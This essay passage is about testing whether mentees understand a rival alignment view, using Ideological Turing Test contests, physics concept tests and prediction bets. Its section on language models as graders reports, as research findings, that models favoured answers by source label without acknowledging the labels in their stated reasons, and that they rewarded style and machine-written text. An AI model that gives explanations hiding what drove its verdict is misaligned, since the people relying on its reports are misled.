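A restatement without understanding passes only if a grader accepts it, and people are surprisingly bad at recognising who shares their views. In 2019 Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans online. They randomly assigned each person to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because", so about half had to lie. Writers could earn a bonus by convincing most of their readers. Another 746 partisans each read 16 of the statements and could earn up to $4 for sorting the real ones from the fakes.

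In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Democrats could not tell real Democrats from Republicans pretending to be Democrats, and Republicans did no better with their own party. Neither group judged its own side's statements any better than the other side's. The researchers measured this with d-prime, which compares how often a reader calls genuine statements real with how often they call fake ones real. A reader who accepts 60 per cent of both kinds scores zero, while one who accepts 70 per cent of the genuine statements and 50 per cent of the fakes scores about 0.5. Readers from both parties scored close to zero on every kind of statement, about what they would have scored by guessing.

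Readers also said "real" too often, although they knew the pile contained fakes and that they could lose money by accepting them. Their confidence did not predict their accuracy. They felt surer whenever they thought a statement was real, so they were as confident about the fakes that fooled them as about the genuine statements they accepted. A mentor who feels certain that a mentee has understood may be having the same experience.

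The statements did contain clues to who the impostors were. Nichols trained several statistical models on them. Most did no better than the readers, but a lasso regression, which picks out the few features that predict best, was right about 70 per cent of the time. A later version that added a language model did better still. It isn't clear what these models detected. If it was a habit of style, a reader who learned to spot it would catch more impostors without learning anything about what the impostors understood.

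Mastroianni and colleagues conclude that the two parties seem to understand each other about as well as they understand themselves. A commenter on Experimental History objected that their test was not really a Turing test, because Turing's judge could ask questions. Anybody can write "I am a Republican", and writing a paragraph is not very different. Mastroianni accepts that fakers might be exposed if they had to write 1,000 words or answer a reader's questions, but adds that genuine partisans might also look suspicious under questioning and that readers might not know what to ask.

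This is a good objection to the claim about understanding. A person can fill a hundred words on why they are a Democrat with slogans, and some of the genuine writers probably did. If so, the impostors only had to match slogans. But a mentor who reads one written page and asks no questions sets the same weak test, so the readers' failure is more relevant to restatement exercises than to American politics.

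### Libresco's atheists and Christians

Leah Libresco, then an atheist blogger, began running contests between atheists and Christians in 2011. Each contestant answered a set of questions twice, once honestly and once as someone on the other side might, and readers rated every set of answers on a four-step scale from atheist to Christian. In the first round, which she reported on her blog at Patheos, 1,133 atheists judged 15 sets of answers, all supposedly by atheists. Christians had written the three most convincing sets, which persuaded 94, 87 and 80 per cent of the judges. Libresco did best of the real atheists, with 71 per cent.

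The second round reversed the roles. In *Christian Round Winners*, Libresco reported that 78 per cent of the Christian judges took her for a Christian, a higher share than any real Christian received. Most of the other atheists were less successful. The averages below are calculated from her published percentages and exclude one contestant she listed as an "Atheist Christian".

| Answers written as | Judges | Convinced by genuine answers (average) | Convinced by impostors (average) | Best impostor | Worst genuine answer |
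|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An atheist | 1,133 atheists | 56% | 62% | 94% | 36% |
| A Christian | 93 Christians | 59% | 49% | 78% | 30% |
| A Christian | 85 atheists | 53% | 55% | 74% | 41% |

The Christian judges had some ability to recognise their own side, but the atheist judges, who numbered more than a thousand, did slightly worse than chance. The averages cover only six atheist and eight Christian contestants, so one unusually good or bad writer could shift them by several points. The contestants were also volunteers who enjoyed arguing about religion.

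In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, a summary of her talk on the contests, Libresco says that one Catholic won easily while posing as an atheist because many atheist judges thought no Christian would appreciate SMBC, a webcomic. She also partly blamed her questions. The first year's questions focused on standards of proof, and she explains in Patheos' *2012 Ideological Turing Test* (2012) that this rewarded Christians who wrote as "boring" atheists. For the second year she asked about trust, authority and aesthetics. The answers were much more varied, and several atheists denounced one another's honest answers as fake or wrong.

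The stranger questions seem to have helped the Christian judges. Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* (2012) reports that the three most convincing entries in that year's Christian round were all genuine, each scoring at least 85 per cent, while the best atheist scored 68. But two of those three Christians had also finished in the top three when posing as atheists. One of them, Gilbert, describes himself in Patheos' *Pencils Down, Masks Off* (2012) as a reactionary Catholic. When he entered again the next year, 42 per cent of the atheist judges rated him "very likely atheist", compared with 28 per cent for the most convincing real atheist. In Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners* (2013), Libresco wonders how many votes he gained by mentioning "System 1/System 2", psychologists' shorthand for intuitive and deliberate thinking.

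### Adherents who sound like fakes

A grader who trusts such signs will also reject people who hold the view. In 2012, two sincere Christians convinced only 35 and 21 per cent of the Christian judges. One was a graduate student who liked postmodernism, and the other had been a Mennonite and a Presbyterian before coming to share the Catholic Church's beliefs. Libresco wondered whether they did badly because her Christian readers were fairly conservative. A commenter on *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* reported a similar complaint from a liberal Christian, whose honest answers did very poorly because judges associated liberalism with atheism.

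The same thing happened in a contest about social justice run by the blogger Ozy. The runner-up, who supports social justice, convinced 75 per cent of readers that he opposed it. In *Intellectual Turing Test Results* he admits that, of the entries by his own side, his honest one tied for the most likely to be fake in readers' eyes, perhaps because he wrote it hurriedly and made it too short.

The contest can make honest entrants sound false. Eve Tushnet wrote the most convincing Christian entry of 2012, which 88 per cent of Christian judges accepted. On her blog at Patheos, she complained that the entry "feels fake to me". She had avoided her usual examples and phrases because readers who knew her writing would have recognised them.

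The commenter who mentioned the liberal Christian argued that if judges expect a typical Christian, an honest Christian who wants them to judge correctly should write like a typical Christian, with a few odd details to sound like a real person. An atheist impostor should do the same, so the contest only tests whether an atheist can sound like a Christian who is imitating the average Christian, which is easier than sounding like a Christian. Libresco answered that she had told people to write their own side's answers honestly. Another reader replied that honest answers can still vary a lot, since an atheist can truthfully emphasize either his dislike of scholastic philosophy or his love of C. S. Lewis.

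### How graders come to rely on shibboleths

While voting was open, Caplan and his readers compared clues on Econlib (2011). Caplan took mentioning obscure atheist authors as strong evidence of a real atheist. He took dwelling on the problem of evil, the argument that a good and all-powerful God would not permit so much suffering, as strong evidence of a fake. Somin, a real atheist, replied that the problem of evil was probably the strongest argument against God's existence.

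Another reader distrusted anyone who mentioned Darwin or consistently refused to capitalise "God". He was sure he had caught a Christian who knew a line from Revelation about the moon turning to blood. An atheist who had grown up Southern Baptist pointed out that he had read the Bible from cover to cover. The atheist had judged entries by counting how many answers mentioned something specific to Christianity, such as Jesus or the Pope. He took zero to mean the writer was an atheist and three or four to mean a Christian. Somebody else asked whether counting words was in the spirit of the experiment.

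Graders can spot a familiar name in a second, but to judge whether an author reasons like an atheist, they have to work out what an atheist would conclude and compare. A shibboleth can also be excellent evidence as long as outsiders don't know it. Suppose 30 per cent of a view's adherents use a certain phrase, and only 3 per cent of outsiders do. If a writer is equally likely to be either, the phrase raises the probability that they are an adherent from 50 to 91 per cent. Once outsiders learn to use it as often as adherents do, it no longer helps the grader tell them apart.

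Graders rarely find out this has happened, because an impostor who passes has no reason to mention it. Libresco published an answer key, so her judges could check their guesses and learn, for example, that Catholics read webcomics. A mentor has no such key. If a mentee passes by using the right phrase without understanding the view, the mentor will remember the mentee as someone who used the phrase and understood, and will trust the phrase more next time.

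Jargon is an especially unreliable sign of understanding in restatement exercises. For years a mentor may have heard "sharp left turn" only from people who had argued about it at length, so using the phrase did indicate understanding. Once the mentor hands out a reading list, a mentee can pick up the phrase in ten minutes.

Questioning the author does not necessarily solve this, because the questioner may also test for signs of group membership. Caplan (2011) listed the kinds of question that would expose him if he posed as a liberal, including those that required a keen ear for a subculture's current vocabulary. He thought he could imitate a liberal of the 1930s more easily than one of his own day. Vocabulary questions would have caught him without showing how well he understood liberal arguments. He also feared questions that openly asked for arguments, because he would get carried away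 and forget that they test whether a person knows what the other side takes for granted. Those questions would at least come closer to testing understanding.

### Language models as graders

Language models may be no harder to fool than people, which is a risk for a mentor who wants to use one to grade many mentees. When Mastroianni and colleagues gave 48 of their statements to GPT-4 in 2024, it was even more likely than people to call them real, and it mistook a sarcastic parody of a Democrat for a sincere statement.

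More recent experiments suggest that models can reward style as well. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav (2026) varied the writing style of answers in mathematics, programming and essay tasks while keeping their correctness the same, and had two models mark them. Style made little difference in mathematics and programming, but every kind of stylistic change affected both models' essay marks, even though Jadhav had instructed them not to let style affect their marks.

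The effects on essays ranged from 0.64 to 4.25 on Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two average marks by the spread of the marks. If marks follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.64 means that the average essay in the favoured style outscores about 74 per cent of those in the other, and at 4.25 the two sets barely overlap. But a model that gives almost the same mark every time can produce a huge *d* from a difference of a point or two, so the figures are better evidence that the bias was consistent than that it would lower a student's mark by much. The contrast between subjects is more worrying for a mentor, because a restatement is an essay, and a grader can't check it as directly as a calculation or a program.

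*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compares the grading of style and substance more directly. Researchers had several language models write the Polish exam for membership of the National Board of Appeal, and both the examining committee and GPT-4o marked the results. The researchers gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. Its marks for style and language were close to the committee's, but it was much more generous about substance, particularly the use of legal provisions and the flow of the logic. It overlooked most of the weaknesses the committee found and gave similar scores to papers of very different quality. A grader may therefore reward a restatement for sounding right even when a mentor has supplied a model answer.

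Labels about an answer's source can affect a model's verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between pairs of answers, each labelled with a supposed author and date. Both models favoured answers labelled as new over those labelled as old, and answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary human. They did not properly acknowledge the labels in explaining their choices, so a mentor who reads a model's explanation of a mark may learn little about what produced the mark.

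If Carla has a language model write her restatement, a model grader may also favor it for that reason. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that language-model reviewers preferred research papers written by language models. Those papers were shorter than the human ones, so the commonly suspected bias toward long answers cannot by itself explain the preference.

*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), however, cites studies in which carefully designed model graders agreed closely with human raters, though in one educational study the agreement was only moderate and GPT-4 tended to be too positive. Newer models may well notice bad logic that GPT-4o missed. None of these experiments used restatements, so we don't know how well a current model would grade one. But agreement with human graders is a low standard here, because a model that agreed perfectly with Libresco's atheist judges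 would also have preferred the Christians.

### Which mentor is reading

A mentor from the mentee's own lineage may know the rival view mainly through its opponents. The 85 atheists who judged Libresco's Christian answers were in that position, and they found the impostors slightly more convincing than the Christians. Libresco noticed that everyone they identified as Christian was either an atheist or a Christian who sounded somewhat liberal. They apparently recognised Christianity best when it resembled their own outlook. Similarly, a MIRI-trained mentor grading Carla's account of the lineage that tests present-day models could easily prefer a version in which its members are secretly almost as pessimistic as MIRI.

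A mentor who knows too little may also be unable to tell good restatements from bad ones. For example, social scientists who did not know gravitational-wave physics gave Collins and everyone else about the same score.

Adherents are less likely to accept an outright error, and the Christian judges show that they sometimes recognise fellow adherents. But they know the arguments well enough to fill in whatever a restatement leaves out. Ben wrote that trained restraints will fail "after the sharp left turn". An adherent reading this remembers why Soares expects capabilities to spread further than good behaviour, and may credit Ben with that reasoning without noticing that he never explained it.

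The same adherent may be harder on a mentee who avoids the jargon. Someone who explains the view in plain words, or starts from an unusual example, has to get every step right, because no familiar phrase prompts the reader to fill a gap. They may also sound like an outsider, as the liberal Christian did. So a mentee who has thought about the view for themselves can score lower than one who has copied it.

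Mentors have reasons to be lenient that Mastroianni's readers didn't have. Those readers didn't know the writers, and the researchers paid them to be right. A mentor knows the mentee, would like to think the teaching has worked, and usually has to justify a failure but not a pass.

### What a pass is worth

If *g* is the share of mentees who grasp the view, *a* the share of those who pass, and *m* the share of mimics who pass, then the probability that a mentee who passes has grasped the view is

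*ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*m*).

Libresco's contests cannot be used to estimate *m*, because some of her impostors presumably did understand the other side, so the figures below are illustrative. They describe 100 mentees, half of whom understand the view, and a lenient grader who passes 90 per cent of those who understand it and 70 per cent of the mimics. In the last column, coaching has raised the mimics' pass rate to 88 per cent without teaching them anything about the view. Such coaching might use copies of old restatements that passed, or a list of phrases the mentor likes.

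| | Uncoached mimics | Coached mimics |
|---|---|---|
| Mentees who grasp the view and pass | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Mimics who pass | 35 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Probability of grasp after a pass | 56% | 51% |
| Probability of grasp after a failure | 25% | 45% |

Before reading anything, the mentor should put the chance that a given mentee grasps the view at 50 per cent. A pass raises that to 56 per cent for an uncoached mentee, and to only 51 per cent for a coached one. After approving 89 of 100 restatements, the mentor knows hardly more about those 89 people than before. Starting with a lower estimate would not help. If only 20 per cent of mentees grasped the view, a pass from an uncoached mentee would raise the probability to 24 per cent.

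A second grader helps less if both graders come from one lineage, because such graders tend to reward the same phrases, and a mimic who has fooled one will probably fool the other. In the uncoached group, a second pass would raise the probability from 50 to 62 per cent if the graders made their mistakes independently, but would not raise it at all if they always agreed.

Coaching also makes failures less informative. In the uncoached group, 15 of the 20 mentees who fail are mimics, so a mentor who treats a failure as a sign of mimicry will usually be right. In the coached group, only 11 fail, and 5 of them understand the view. Those five may have failed because they wrote too briefly or used their own words.

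## Changing the exercise so that mimicry fails

A mentor can catch more mimics by asking for something they could not have copied. Physics students can also pass by repeating what they have read, so their teachers have studied this problem far more closely than alignment researchers have.

### Physics students who could do the algebra

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) describes a multiple-choice test of whether students understand Newton's idea of force. Each question offers the Newtonian answer alongside wrong answers that common sense suggests, such as that a moving object must have a force pushing it along. Most physics professors at first thought the questions too trivial to be informative, but were shocked by how badly their own students did.

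| Course | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Regular physics in Arizona high schools (612 students) | 27% | 48% |
| Wells's own regular high-school class (18 students) | 28% | 64% |
| Conventional course at Arizona State University (139 students) | 52% | 63% |
| Conventional course at Harvard (186 students) | Not reported | 77% |

Hestenes and colleagues take a score of at least 80 per cent to mean that someone thinks about force as Newton did, and even the Harvard average was lower. Wells replaced lectures with laboratory work and discussion, and his students gained much more than the other Arizona classes. He knew the test's questions, though he and his colleagues say he took great care not to teach to them.

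Eric Mazur, who taught introductory physics at Harvard, did not expect his own students to have this problem. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer* (2007), he writes that after a couple of months all students can recite Newton's third law (two colliding objects push on each other equally hard), and most can use it in calculations. But many believe that a heavy truck pushes harder on a light car than the car pushes back.

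In 1991 Mazur put two problems about electric circuits in the same midterm exam, one at the beginning and one at the end. The first asked what happens in a simple circuit when someone closes a switch, and needed no calculation. The second required students to set up and solve two equations. Most physicists would call the first problem easier, but 39 per cent of the students did substantially worse on it than on the second. Another 9 per cent did substantially worse on the second, and 52 per cent scored about the same on both. Some students got full marks on the second problem and no marks on the first.

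Over 40 per cent of the class thought that closing the switch would not change the current through the battery. This one mistake explains many of the low scores, so the difference in marks may exaggerate how much the students had misunderstood. But Mazur found the same pattern in many other pairs of problems that semester. He concluded that students could do well on standard problems by memorising procedures, and that this could completely mislead even an experienced teacher.

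The parallel with restatement is imperfect, because a physics student is supposed to adopt Newton's view, while a mentee only has to reason from a view they may reject. One of Mazur's students noticed the difference and asked whether to answer as Mazur had taught them or as they themselves thought. A mentor wants the first kind of answer, and some students who did badly on a test like the Inventory might have been able to give it if asked. But in a graded exam they had every reason to answer as Mazur had taught them, and many still could not.

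### Transfer questions

A transfer question is about a case that the view's published texts do not cover. It tests whether a mentee can work out what adherents would conclude from different facts, which is the ability on Hills's list that Ana had and Ben lacked.

Suppose Carla's mentor asks which model a company should use if it can run only one experiment on a new method of supervision. Nobody would be able to tell whether the method had worked on the company's largest model, but the result would be clear on a much smaller one. Carla's notes repeatedly praise testing the most capable systems, so she picks the largest. A mentee who knows that adherents rely on trial and correction would probably pick the smaller one, because its result would show whether the method needed correcting.

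Carla could still have guessed right, since there were only two options. Swackhamer interviewed 20 of Wells's students about their Inventory answers and found that they fairly often chose the Newtonian answer for a non-Newtonian reason, but rarely made the opposite mistake. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat all but high scores as an upper limit on what a student understands. A mentor should treat a verdict given without a reason the same way, and ask for the reason too.

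Asking for a reason brings back some of the original problem, because a mimic can write a fluent one. Changing the case and asking again helps. If the result would be equally clear on either model, an adherent would probably prefer the larger one, because it is closer to the systems they worry about. A mentee who has only learned to say "the smaller model" will get this case wrong.

Libresco's second-year questions about trust and aesthetics produced more varied answers, but an unusual question tests understanding of a view only if the view's generators affect the answer.

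A mimic can game a transfer question by learning it in advance, or by taking it home and asking a language model. They can also hedge by saying that an adherent would see some merit in both experiments but would want more details. The mentor can make hedging harder by supplying the details and asking for a choice, though an adherent might sincerely want to hedge too.

### Working out the answer before reading it

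A mentor can also give a mentee the adherents' assumptions and a question the adherents have already answered, and ask the mentee to answer it before reading the adherents' conclusion. This tests whether the mentee can reason from the assumptions to the conclusion, a step they could copy in an ordinary restatement. A mimic has nothing to copy here and will tend to fall back on the view's general mood, as Ben did.

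The adherents have already published their answer, so the mentee can compare it with their own and learn from the differences without a grader. The obvious way to cheat is to read the published answer first. A well-read mentee may have done so years ago and forgotten where the idea came from. The answer may also have been in a language model's training data.

Mimicry is harder when the exercise uses new research. When an experiment is published, a mentee can write down what two named adherents will say about it, and why, before either has commented. If they respond later that week, the mentor can compare their responses with the mentee's predictions. The reasons matter as much as the verdicts, since a mentee who always predicts that a pessimist will be unimpressed will often be right.

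### Questions from an adherent

In a live exchange, an adherent can follow up a vague answer and keep changing the case until the mentee has to reason. A mimic may contradict their first answer by the third question. The exchange tests several of Hills's abilities at once, including the ability to follow an explanation well enough to use it a minute later.

The adherent can give away the answer without meaning to. Hestenes interviewed 16 graduate students about the Inventory questions they had missed, and three clearly did not understand Newton's third law. He questioned them until all three could recognise, explain and correct each mistake. This was good teaching, but anyone who saw only the end of those interviews would have thought the students had understood the law from the start. An adherent testing a mentee should therefore note the mentee's answer before giving any hint.

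A mimic can also steer the conversation toward prepared topics or ask so many questions that the adherent does most of the explaining. An adherent may test for shibboleths, which Caplan feared would expose him as a false liberal. Preparing two or three cases beforehand makes it less likely that the adherent will spend the whole time finding out which authors the mentee has read.

Interviews take a lot of time, but a mentor may not need to interview every mentee. Hestenes and colleagues say that physics teachers need not repeat them with every class, because students everywhere have the same misconceptions. Similarly, an adherent of a rival view might be able to interview ten mentees, collect their most common mistakes, and write questions that anyone making those mistakes would get wrong. This would work less well if mentees relied on language models, whose mistakes may be different.

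### What arguing for the other side does to feelings

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, compared debating with writing, but they measured feelings and opinions instead of understanding. They had 203 students at an American university argue about issues such as abortion and affirmative action. Some debated by anonymous chat and others only wrote. Within each format, they randomly assigned students to argue for their own side or the opposite side. Other students judged who was pretending and who had the better argument, and participants earned more if the judges found them both sincere and persuasive.

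The researchers asked participants how warmly they felt toward people on each side of the issue, and used the lower of the two ratings. Students who wrote for the opposite side became warmer by 0.45 standard deviations immediately afterwards, but the effect was no longer detectable weeks later. Those who debated for the opposite side became warmer by 0.26 at first and were 0.37 above their starting point at the follow-up. Opinions shifted too. Students who wrote for the opposite side moved 0.91 standard deviations toward it, and most of that shift lasted.

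The evidence that debate has the more lasting benefit is weak. Gamba and colleagues did not randomly assign students to debate or write, and they ran the writing sessions after all the debates. Only 118 of the 203 students answered the follow-up, including 13 of the 25 who had written for the opposite side. Debating for the opposite side did not improve feelings detectably more than debating for one's own side, so some of the benefit may have come simply from talking to someone.

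None of these results shows that a participant understood the other side better. A person can feel warmer toward opponents they still misunderstand, and can change their opinion after inventing an argument that no opponent would use. Students the judges thought sincere did not change their feelings or opinions reliably more than the rest. Adherents didn't test the pretenders in the debates either, because the researchers paired each pretender with someone who had started on the same side of the issue. A supporter of abortion rights who posed as an opponent, for example, debated another supporter. A mentor who wants mentees to be kinder to a rival lineage might try this exercise, but would need a separate test of what the mentees had learned.

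### Restating the view without its vocabulary

A mentor can list a view's special terms and ask for a restatement that uses none of them. This tests whether the mentee can explain the reasoning in their own words. A mimic who relied on "sharp left turn" has to say what turns, and why it turns at that moment. *Evaluating Concept Learning*, a set of slides on physics teaching, notes that the Inventory's questions similarly use common speech instead of physics jargon and describe more or less realistic situations.

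The easiest way to get around a ban on technical terms is to replace each one with a synonym. "Its abilities will spread further than its good behaviour" contains no jargon, but a mentee can produce it from the standard sentence with a thesaurus, and a language model can do the same for a whole page. Hestenes interviewed graduate students, and a third of those who did not fully understand the Inventory's concepts could state Archimedes' principle, which says that the upward force on an object in a fluid equals the weight of the fluid it displaces. But they didn't know that this force exists because the pressure is greater lower down. Asking them why the water pushes upward would have exposed that gap, whereas banning technical terms would not have, since the principle is easy to state without any.

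Banning technical terms can also be unfair to a mentee who understands the view, because some of those terms mark distinctions that ordinary words blur. The ban works best as a way to prompt questions. The mentor reads the plain version, picks the sentence that the view seems to depend on most, and asks what makes it true.

### Where adherents disagree

People who share a conclusion may hold it for different reasons, as Soares and someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible would. Asking a mentee where a view's adherents disagree, and why, tests whether the mentee can trace different conclusions to different underlying reasons. A mimic tends to know the view as a single position and, when pressed for a disagreement, may say that some adherents are more worried than others, which is true of almost any group.

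A mentor can also use the choice between two experiments here. One adherent might fund the smaller model because a clear result is worth more. Another might fund the largest because small models have misled researchers before and even a confusing result could reveal a new kind of failure. A mentee who can explain both choices, and say what each adherent would need to believe to switch, probably understands the view better than one who confidently gives the majority's answer.

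A mimic can prepare by memorising famous disputes and who took which side, so the mentor can ask how two of those people would disagree about a case neither has discussed. Physics has no close parallel at this level, because everyone who accepts Newton's laws agrees that the truck and the car push on each other equally hard.

### What evidence would move them

The last change is to ask what evidence would make an adherent more or less confident. To answer well, a mentee has to know which expectations the view depends on. A mimic will often name the opposite of the conclusion, saying that adherents would worry less if a superintelligent AI turned out to be friendly. That is correct, but anyone could work it out from the conclusion alone. The mentor should ask for something people could observe in the next few years, and roughly how much it would change an adherent's mind.

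This is hard even for experts. In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which their views of AI progress differed. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, and Yudkowsky more abrupt jumps. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for high-school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave less than an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 per cent. Christiano separately gave less than a 4 per cent chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem under the same conditions.

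Even these terms caused confusion. In the original exchange, both men had spoken of the end of 2025, which would have allowed systems built after that summer's contest. On the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that he had said less than 4 per cent during that exchange. He raised his figure after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, and hoped that the bet would be decided by systems built before the contest.

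In July 2025 OpenAI and Google reported gold-level results at the IMO. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that OpenAI's experimental model worked through the problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* reports that a Google model officially reached the same standard. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and missing the sixth, which is meant to be the hardest. The results favored Yudkowsky on the main prediction, although readers of Christiano's post disagreed about whether the first announcement met the exact terms. Neither result counted against Christiano's lower figure for the hardest problem.

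The outcome favours Yudkowsky only modestly. If he gave an AI winning gold a 16 per cent chance and Christiano gave it 8, the win doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, and an observer who had trusted them equally should now give him a weight of 67 per cent. If no AI had won gold, the observer should have given Christiano only 52 per cent, because both men thought a gold unlikely. Christiano published this arithmetic in advance but agreed that following it strictly would be unreasonable, since neither man had thought carefully about the Olympiad.

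The gold is also weak evidence of why either man was right or wrong. Christiano had roughly doubled his estimate after learning how medals work, which has nothing to do with whether AI progress is smooth. In some years solving four of the six problems is enough for gold, so the result depends partly on which problems the organisers choose. One reader said he would take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but probably for different reasons. Likewise, a mentee could have predicted which man would give the higher number without knowing either man's reasons.

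Searching for a bet is more useful to a mentor than the bet's result. Yudkowsky tried to restate Christiano's generators as predictions by naming events that would be more likely if Christiano were right. Christiano rejected some of the implied predictions, saying he did not expect many programmers ever to earn over 10 million dollars, or anyone to spend 10 trillion dollars training one model before people had faced the risks of misaligned AI. He instead offered a 25 per cent chance that automation would drive four consecutive years of economic growth above 10 per cent before 2045. But he admitted that Yudkowsky would find it hard to win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended.

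They also looked for events Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so he could make a surprising prediction of his own, but found no clear-cut disagreement that would be settled in time. Christiano remarked that worldviews usually get "modestly undermined" rather than falsified. One reader complained of losing track of the "generating models" behind the disagreement by the time the two agreed on something to bet on.

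So a mentor should not expect a mentee to name one decisive experiment. A good answer might list three observations that would each shift an adherent's view a little, and explain which assumption each one bears on. If an adherent rejects one of them, as Christiano did, the mentee learns something that a polished restatement would probably have hidden. A mimic can still memorise the observations that adherents have mentioned in public, so the mentor should ask about one they haven't mentioned.

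### How much one good answer adds

In the earlier example of 100 uncoached mentees, half understand the view. Suppose 70 per cent of those who understand it and 20 per cent of mimics answer a transfer question well.

| What the mentor requires | Mentees who understand and succeed | Mimics who succeed | Probability of understanding after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved restatement | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 56% |
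| A good answer to one transfer question | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 78% |
| Both of these | About 32 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 82% |
| Good answers to two transfer questions | About 25 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 92% |

The last two rows assume that the results are independent, so a mimic who passes the restatement is no more likely than other mimics to answer the transfer question well. Each success then multiplies the odds of understanding by the success rate of those who understand divided by the success rate of the mimics. This ratio is 90/70, or about 1.3, for the restatement and 70/20, or 3.5, for the transfer question.

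Assuming independence is generous, because a confident manner may help with both tasks. If all ten mimics who answered the transfer question well were among the 35 whose restatements passed, success on both tasks would justify only 76 per cent confidence that a mentee understands the view. The transfer question alone would justify slightly more, because also requiring the restatement would exclude some mentees who understand the view and none of the successful mimics.

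Greater confidence in a pass also means failing more people who understand. One transfer question fails 15 of the 50 who understand, and requiring two good answers fails about half of the 50. This is acceptable if the mentor only wants to know what to teach next, since a wrongly failed mentee loses an hour. But a programme that uses the exercise for admissions would reject people it wants to admit.

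### What the changes cost

The most obvious drawback is the time adherents would have to spend. Hestenes spent more than half an hour with most of his 16 graduate students. At half an hour each, interviewing 100 mentees would take an adherent 50 hours. The adherents best able to judge are often busy researchers who have little reason to help a rival lineage train its newcomers. Recorded arguments between adherents could replace some of these interviews if the mentor stops each recording before a reply, as Collins did for his readers.

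New questions in conceptual alignment research have no agreed answers. Carla's mentor, who belongs to the MIRI lineage, can only guess which of the two experiments its rivals would choose, so it would help to put each question to two or three of them first. If they give the same verdict for similar reasons, the mentor can mark mentees' answers against it. If they differ, the mentor can still check whether a mentee's verdict follows from assumptions that at least one of them holds. If they can't agree on what matters, the question is better left for discussion.

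Some mentees understand a view but answer badly under pressure or in a second language. Of Hestenes's 16 graduate students, only two understood every concept on the Inventory, and one of those two had missed several questions because of poor English. Ten had moderate to severe trouble with the English text, and Hestenes and colleagues dropped two problems from the original version because students misread them more often than not. Mentors can reduce these errors by letting mentees read the case in advance, giving them time to think and accepting corrected answers. But a mentee who has the case for a day can also ask a language model about it. Half an hour with the case and a pen in a quiet room may be a fair compromise.

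Coaching will eventually prepare mentees for any fixed set of questions. If it raised the mimics' success rate on a transfer question from 20 to 60 per cent, a good answer would justify only 54 per cent confidence that a mentee understands, less than an approved restatement from an uncoached mentee. Hestenes and colleagues warn that students can memorise the Inventory's answers as easily as anything else, and that teachers who discuss its questions in class can no longer use it as a test. An unusual pattern of answers, such as a whole class choosing the same wrong one, can reveal that someone has taught to the test. A mentor with five mentees has too few answers to detect such a pattern, and will have to keep writing new cases.

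Practice on such questions can also teach, if mentees have to argue for their answers. Mazur began to interrupt his lectures with short conceptual questions. Students had a minute to answer alone, then tried to convince a neighbour, then answered again. On one question about buoyancy, 29 per cent changed from a wrong answer to the right one and 3 per cent did the reverse. In the first year of this method, his class gained about twice as much on the Force Concept Inventory as a conventionally taught class, and students also did better on an old exam of standard problems. Crouch and Mazur (2001), in *Peer Instruction*, report improvements in both conceptual reasoning and problem solving over ten years of teaching this way. A mentor could use the same method with a group of mentees and a new alignment result. The mentor should collect the first answers before anyone talks, because after the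 discussion a mimic can repeat what the most convincing neighbour said.
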